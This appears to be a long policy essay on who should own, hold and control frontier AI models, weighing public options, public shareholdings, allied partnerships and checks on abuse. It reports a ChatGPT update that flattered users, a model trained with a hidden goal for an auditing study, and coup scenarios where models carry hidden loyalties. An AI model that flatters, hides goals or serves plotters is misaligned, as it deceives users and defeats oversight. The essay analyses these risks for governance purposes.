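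A more basic objection follows from the essay's account of the market. If free models are only months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the public would lose little if the two companies closed. Several commenters thought the government should let them fail, and one expected private buyers to buy what was left. The best reply is that both companies keep producing new methods, and free models might improve more slowly without them. The developers of those models could also stop giving them away. This is a reasonable case for keeping the research teams together, but a weaker one for buying the data centres.

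The plan also depends on a failure that hasn't happened. Anthropic successfully sold shares three months after the essay appeared, so the plan is a contingency for now.

### A public option

In September 2024, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, proposed building public AI alongside private developers. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, calls for the government to build its own data centres, train its own models and hire its own experts.

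Their main argument is that public ownership would make governments less dependent on private suppliers. In 2023 Elon Musk acknowledged that he had refused to extend his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces, and they ask whether one businessman should have that power over a war. A government with its own AI could keep working if a supplier refused to cooperate. It could also bargain better, because it would understand the technology and could do the work itself if the offers were poor. And it could build things companies have little reason to build, such as tools for veterans' benefits or AI safety research.

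They would also regulate private AI companies like utilities. Under one of their rules, a company that provides infrastructure could not also sell services that rely on it, just as the law once barred railways from owning the coal they carried. Applied strictly, this rule would force Google to separate its chips, cloud business and models. Private firms would still own their weights, but several of the largest would have to break up, so the regulation could change who owns frontier AI more than the public data centres would.

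The weakest claim in Sitaraman and Pascal's paper is that the government "is generally quite good at" guarding dangerous materials and state secrets. They cite cyberweapons as one example, but the NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools that others then published.

### What the US government already owns

The US government already has a good deal of compute, most of it in the Energy Department's laboratories. El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne were the three fastest ranked supercomputers in the world when El Capitan opened in late 2024. The department owns all three and hires contractors to run them. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, while outside scientists compete for time on the other two.

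These machines are small by commercial AI standards. Together they drew about 93 megawatts in the tests for the world ranking, and the New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic can draw about eleven times as much. They also have to run simulations that need more precise arithmetic than AI training does.

Ownership of newer machines is less clear. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a system at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, along with two AMD systems at Oak Ridge. An official told Reuters that the department would host the AMD systems, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. So some computers inside a government laboratory may depend on private money and serve private customers.

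President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research by combining the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The next month, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed agreements to take part. The companies contribute models they already own, so the mission gives scientists better access to AI without giving the state ownership of frontier weights.

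The government can also own just the land under private data centres. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites for this: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Companies lease the land and pay for the buildings, though the government could write security rules or a right to computing time into the leases.

Sitaraman and Pascal thought that earlier federal programmes relied too much on companies. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing time, depended partly on chips and services that large AI firms contributed. In 2024 the President asked Congress for $455 million for an Energy Department AI programme, which is about what Amazon plans to spend every eighteen hours in 2026.

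Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, uses the same gap to argue against a public option. He writes that most of the money for public AI would go to duplicating infrastructure that companies have already built, and very little to applications that help veterans or the poor. He also argues that much AI software is already open source, so the government can use and improve it without building everything itself. He thinks AI development could move abroad if utility-style regulation became too strict.

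He was less convincing about dependence. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld something critical from the government over a political disagreement. Anthropic came close when it refused to drop its limits on military use, although it was the government that then stopped using the product. But the military had other suppliers, and paying several private firms costs far less than building a public one.

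A public option therefore makes most sense if it is small. The government could use its own clusters for secret work, safety testing and research that has no commercial customer, and buy its other AI services from private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that a public option might serve only public uses, but think it would still put pressure on private suppliers. That pressure would be slight if the public models were years behind private ones, but building and testing even old models would keep some officials in practice.

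### Public shares

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), any AI company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in its own stock. A seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares and vote them "to block decisions that hurt the American people".

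Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and have the power to slow development (Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*). He expects the fund holding the public's 50% stake to be worth about $7 trillion. That implies the companies are worth $14 trillion together, far more than the specialised developers were worth that June, so he presumably includes larger companies such as Google and Microsoft. If so, the public would own half of each of the companies that own most of the clusters.

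The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 343 million people ≈ $1,020 each.

The direct payments would use up the whole 5%. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also lists housing and other public needs among the bill's purposes, but money for those would have to come from growth in the companies' value. Many AI companies pay shareholders little or nothing. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to raise the money, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years (50% × 0.95¹⁰).

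Others have suggested smaller stakes. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly had a stake of about 5% in mind. In June President Trump said that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to fund investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

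A 5% stake would give the public some money but almost no control. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, the stake would be worth about $87.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $13. The government would have at most 5% of the votes, too few to outvote the founders.

A public shareholder would have no right to the model weights, which belong to the company. Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, but its right to use OpenAI's models comes from separate agreements. Shareholders also don't normally vote on product releases, so the company would keep custody of the weights, run the models and decide on their release.

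A government can hold a share that carries special powers regardless of its size. In 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share gives the President a veto over certain decisions, such as moving production abroad, but no claim on the profits. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases, but Congress could create the same veto by law without a share.

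Sanders's proposed 50% stake would come much closer to control. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*, written before he introduced the bill, describes a plan to give the government as many board seats as the other owners. The government's directors could then block a release if the board voted on it, but they couldn't order one. The company would still own the weights, keep custody of them and run the models.

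TAG24 notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may hold no more than 10% of any public company. The cap helps keep the fund an ordinary investor. Sanders wants influence as well as income, so a low cap would defeat his purpose.

The two aims could conflict, because every American would receive a payment that depended on the value of AI companies, and a commission that blocked a profitable release would reduce those payments. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Sanders also wants a moratorium on new data centres, which would probably lower the value of his fund. He would presumably reply that private owners already have a strong incentive to oppose a pause, and that a commission answerable to the public would at least consider one. Giving safety decisions to a separate regulator would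 reduce the conflict, but it would also remove much of the reason for giving the fund votes.

TAG24 gave the bill "virtually no chance" of passing, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Trump's idea has fewer opponents in his own party, but the September accord gave the public no shares.

### A partnership among allies

A national project could alarm other countries and would be very expensive, so some researchers propose a shared one. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and leading AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which several allies shared the costs and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. He admits the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

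The partners would begin with one pilot cluster and expand only if it worked. They would agree to buy the next generation of chips before manufacturers produced them. If the project succeeded, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first and perhaps exclusively, and private developers would have to join or settle for smaller models. As in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, control of compute would achieve most of what a ban or seizure might.

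Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them and companies helping to build and run them. Users abroad could reach a model over the internet, or a licensed body in each country could hold a copy of the weights. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel under inspection to reactors elsewhere, but inspectors can't account for weights as they do for fuel.

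He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding war and resisting misuse. A national project comes first on security, and private projects on feasibility, since they already exist. The rankings are his own, and he says researchers don't agree on them.

Belfield expects the US government to make the project's final decisions after consulting its allies, because votes could lead to deadlock or leave the US outvoted. Allies might not want to spend billions on a project they can't control. He answers that they could still leave, taking skilled people and access to vital suppliers with them. Those suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. But he doubts that Asian allies would use this power, since they rely on the US for defence.

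Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with strong research and industry but too little money to build frontier AI alone, pool their clusters, researchers and data without the United States. The joint effort would have a few central sites and managers who can act quickly. Otherwise, these countries can buy American or Chinese models and risk losing access, or do without and fall behind. Washington's restriction of Fable 5 is an example of the risk to access.

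The founding members would decide whether to license the models, offer them through a central service, publish the weights or combine these methods. A member with its own copy of a model could keep using it after a dispute, but one that relied on a central service could lose access, just as it could with an American company.

Both papers include cost forecasts, which the table gives in billions of dollars. The table lists Belfield's clusters under the year of the training run they would support.

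| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run, Abecassis and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 | |
| Leading cluster, Abecassis and colleagues | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 | |
| Leading training run, Belfield | 0.1–1 | | | 1–10 | 10–100 |
| Leading cluster, Belfield | 1–10 | | | 10–100 | 100–1,000 |

Abecassis and colleagues extended past trends, multiplying the cost of a training run by 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by 1.9. Their cluster figures already look too low. They expected the leading cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026, but New Carlisle passed one gigawatt that year, and Belfield expected a cluster of that size to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method has serious limitations. A partnership that based its budget on their figures could end up with a fraction of the computing power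 it needed.

The partnership would also need American chips, so the US government could still stop it. The paper argues that the partnership doesn't have to match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less. It also suggests that an ethical public project could attract talent, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, many of whom might not return. Even if the partnership fell short, its members would have better computing clusters and more experts, but they would still depend on the leading models.

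### Who would hold what

| Proposal | Title | Custody | Operation | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central US project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Unspecified; companies could keep theirs | Government | Government project | Largely a board with legal powers |
| Public laboratories (Schneier and Sanders) | State for weights, public utilities for compute | Same as title | Public agencies and utilities | Public agencies, under Congress |
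| Public option (Sitaraman and Pascal) | State for public systems, firms for private ones | Same as title | Public employees for public systems, firms for private ones | Each owner, with firms under utility-style rules |
| 50% public shareholding (Senator Sanders) | Company; the public owns half the shares | Company and its cloud hosts | Company | Company, with a possible public block |
| 5% public stake (Altman's reported idea) | Company; the public owns 5% of the shares | Company and its cloud hosts | Company | Company |
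| US-led allied partnership (Belfield) | Shared for compute, unsettled for weights | Guarded US sites, perhaps licensed copies abroad | Partnership with private firms | Mainly the US government |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Members, on terms they would negotiate | A few central sites and members' clusters | Appointed managers | Left to the founding members |

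## Which holder would be harder to restrain from abuse?

Even if nobody could steal the best model's weights, whoever lawfully controlled them could use the model to spy on people or ruin competitors. With a capable enough model, they might be able to seize power. A government would probably be harder to stop than a company, because it employs the police, prosecutors and regulators who would have to stop it. But a company is easier to stop only while it has competitors and while officials are willing to act against it.

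### What a company could do

Companies have a reason to release models before they are sure of them. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought an update to ChatGPT behaved oddly, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials liked it. The update flattered people and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started both companies because they didn't trust companies like Google and Meta with AI, and argue that the same market incentives then took over. Their argument is too sweeping, since Anthropic recently delayed training its next model, but nothing obliges Anthropic to do so again.

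The people who make decisions at private AI developers answer to few others. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

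A company can also withdraw a service that a state depends on. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Many people welcomed the decision, but Microsoft was using the same power that Elon Musk used when he limited Ukraine's use of Starlink.

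Changing what a model tells people is less visible. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and then published the instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude, but they might never have noticed a slight bias trained into the weights.

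### What a government could do

Mass surveillance used to need a huge staff. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees, one for every 180 people in the country, and more than 170,000 informants. They still couldn't listen to everyone. A government with its own frontier model and enough chips could use them to read and summarise every message it collected, without recruiting anyone who might object or talk.

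Democracies have also spied on their own citizens. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme against political groups, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The public learned of the programme only because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania.

Secrecy can keep such programmes out of court. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their own messages. Four months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order for the phone records of Verizon customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the collection of phone records was illegal.

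Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee public AI laboratories more rigorously than investors oversee private ones. Congress might well do better on prices, advertising and public access, which voters can see, but it would find secret uses harder to supervise. When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude in 2026, it had to negotiate with Anthropic, and the dispute became public. If the government had owned Claude, an official could have removed the limits with an internal order.

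A company can do a great deal of harm with a model, but it has no army and can't arrest people. A government that held the only frontier model would also have an army and police, and its opponents would have none of these.

### How fewer holders could make a coup easier

Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, have examined this danger most closely. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group might use very advanced AI to take over a country. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how the number of developers would affect the risk. Together, the two papers support an argument with five steps:

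1. Seizing a country normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed after an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building.
2. AI that could do these people's work would make their consent unnecessary.
3. The plotters would need AI that obeyed them and not the law. A leader might order this openly, or somebody might train a hidden loyalty into the model. With only one project, fewer outside experts could find it.
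4. The plotters would also need abilities that nobody else had. Competing developers sell their best models to keep customers, which spreads those abilities, while a single project could keep its best model to itself.
5. A single project would work more closely with the head of government, because a president has time to deal closely with only a few organisations. The people who controlled the AI and those who controlled the army would then be less able to check each other.

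The second step is the most speculative, since current models can't patrol a street. But they can already do some of the work of analysts, hackers and censors, so a government could abuse them long before they could replace an army. None of the steps requires state ownership, and a company with a long lead over its competitors could satisfy the third and fourth.

Barnett and Scher reach a similar ranking in a different way. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as high under a US national project and medium under light regulation of private firms.

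Having more developers also means having more people who might try something. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the head of any project has a 2% chance of ever attempting a coup, and that an attempt by the head of the only project would succeed half the time. The chance of a successful coup is then 1%. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

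Five projects are therefore safer than one only if the other four, together with their models' users, can cut an attempt's chance of success from 50% to about 10% or less. They might manage this if they were only weeks behind the plotter. If they were a year behind, they would add to the number of possible plotters without doing much to stop one.

### Would one project slow the race?

The main argument for a single project, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, is that it could pause without falling behind a domestic competitor. A related argument is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build an AI system that nobody can control. Competitors may be unable to undo such an accident, even if they could undo a coup.

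Forethought replies that regulation could also slow competing developers, for example by requiring them all to get approval from a single body before training a much more capable model. It adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. But customers reward safety only when they can recognise it, and at first many of them preferred OpenAI's flattering update even though it was worse.

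Combining the American developers' chips might lengthen the US lead in the race with China, which would leave more time for a pause near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. Barnett and Scher list "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of light regulation and "arms race" among those of a national project, which suggests that a merger would partly replace a race between companies with a race between countries.

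A single project can pause more easily than five competitors can, but only if its leaders want to, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence knew that Germany had no serious programme, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

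Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought calls the question "very unclear". The guess rests partly on its researchers' view that AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. Someone who thought that risk much higher would give more weight to the ability to stop development. But Barnett and Scher, who think it is much higher, also reject a national project and want an international halt.

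Forethought thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects, and suggests some intermediate arrangements. A central project could be limited to safety tests and the first stage of training, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. If developers stayed separate, the leader could be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. Either arrangement would limit the leader's advantage, but would also make theft and misuse easier by putting powerful weights in more hands.

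Foreign governments could also act as a check. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run by several governments. Foreign partners would have a strong reason to object if the American president tried to take the project over, but they could do more than object only if the project couldn't run without them.

### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of a developer, buys its models and writes its safety rules has reasons to regulate it leniently. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports a count of these stakes by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, says the second Trump administration took the stakes without congressional approval, and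 compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

Trump has also considered buying a stake in Nvidia. He said in November 2026 that he would have "loved" to, but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The worry is reasonable, because the government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips, so each export licence would change the value of the government's shares. The government already has a milder conflict of interest, because in August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales.

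If a strict safety rule cut Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value by 10%, the public would lose $8.75 billion on paper with a 5% stake, and $87.5 billion with the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants.

A government that owns shares in particular companies has a reason to favour them. Corporate tax also gives it a share of profits, and the US rate of 21% is much larger than a 5% stake, but the tax applies to all companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman's proposed 5% stake would apply to every leading AI company. The government would then have no reason to favour one of them over another, but it would still lose money if start-ups or free models took their customers.

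Kalash warns that companies might offer shares as "political insurance" against lawsuits and regulation. He proposes keeping any public stake in a ring-fenced fund, separate from the ministries that regulate, buy or use AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial mandate. The companies would get no protection from competition law or liability, no preference in government contracts and no promise of a bailout.

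The fund would make it harder for a minister to influence a company through the state's shares, but it wouldn't remove the government's financial interest, because ministers would still know that a strict rule would lower the fund's value. Norway's sovereign wealth fund largely avoids this problem by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American AI fund would have to invest at home, in companies the government does regulate. A fund without votes also couldn't restrain the companies, so it makes sense as a way to share profits, but safety would have to come from separate laws.

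### Foreign trust

Public ownership might also put off foreign customers. Buntz quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, as saying that "nobody is going to trust" an American developer if the US government owns a share of it. Marcus compared this to American distrust of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

The comparison is useful, but it undermines his emphasis on ownership. Huawei says its employees own it, and the United States distrusts it mainly because Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. American law can also require American companies to hand over foreigners' data. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told Buntz that Europeans might prefer the French developer Mistral as AI becomes a matter of national security. He said this before Trump raised the idea of public shares that day. France's public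 investment bank owns part of Mistral, so Europeans who preferred it would presumably care more about which state has influence than about whether a state owns shares.

"Nobody" is also too strong. After Snowden's leaks, the German government ended a contract with Verizon, but American companies still had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. Foreign customers accept a lot of risk when they have no equally good alternative. Free AI models only a few months behind give them one, so AI developers could lose more business from a US government stake than cloud companies lost from the leaks.

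### Checks on the lawful holder

| Check | On a company | On a government |
|---|---|---|
| Divided custody | Strong if the other keyholders are independent | Strong only if some keyholders are outside the executive |
| Several approvals for access | Binds staff, less so the chief executive | Binds officials, less so the president |
| Logs open to legislators | Strong if a law requires it | Useful, but officials can delay or hide records |
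| Outside auditors | Strong if they get full access | Weak if the president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Strong | Weak against secret acts, and slow against open ones |
| Staff who refuse or report | Strong while staff can easily find other jobs | Weaker, because secrecy laws punish leaks |

Custody of model weights can be divided, even though they are just a file. The holder encrypts the weights and splits the key among, say, five bodies, so that any three together can decrypt the weights. In the standard method, the key is the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each body gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two reveal nothing about it.

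The organisation that runs the internet's central address directory has protected its master key in a similar way since 2010. At least three of seven volunteers, who come from several countries, must bring the cards or keys needed to use it. The system has worked well apart from minor problems, such as a jammed safe that delayed a meeting in 2020. But the volunteers meet only a few times a year, while a model runs all day. Once the weights are unlocked, whoever operates the computers can misuse the model unless the chips enforce limits on its use.

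Requiring several approvals works better on subordinates than on leaders. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president alone can give the order. Hastings-Woodhouse would address this by requiring more than a simple majority of an expert board to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model or first using it inside the project. She also proposes an emergency pause that junior staff could start, but they would need increasingly senior approval to keep it going.

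Reviewers have used logs to uncover abuse by governments. In 2020 and early 2021, FBI staff improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for people who had protested against police violence and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found many of these searches in the logs. The FBI then required staff to opt in to searching the database and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches about Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 120,000 in 2022, although one large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure.

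Legislators have had trouble restraining state agencies. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed a computer network used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. The CIA's director apologised, and a review board recommended no punishment.

Access is critical for auditors. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. A law could require every private developer to give auditors the same access.

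Auditors of a government also need protection from it. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, and the Pentagon's must report to Congress twice a year. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the notice required by law. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling the project's board on the one that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. That board has five members, at most three from one party, and can only advise, so she would give hers binding powers. A president could still dismiss its members, as Trump did with a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has binding powers, in June 2025.

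Employees have restrained companies several times. In 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew it. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped its general promise not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI used to make departing staff risk losing their shares unless they promised not to criticise it, but ended this practice in 2024 after the press found out. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks at large AI developers.

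Government scientists have had less success. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached President Truman. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical objections to a three-person panel, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar system for an AI project, with a representative to keep the objector anonymous, because agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite rules forbidding it. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger would be hard to prove for a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

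Staff can check abuse by refusing to work, but only where their work is still needed. As AI takes over more of that work, the models would have to provide part of this check, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. A company can do this now, but a government buyer may see such refusals as a defect. The D.C. Circuit has already counted Claude's refusals as manipulation of the product.
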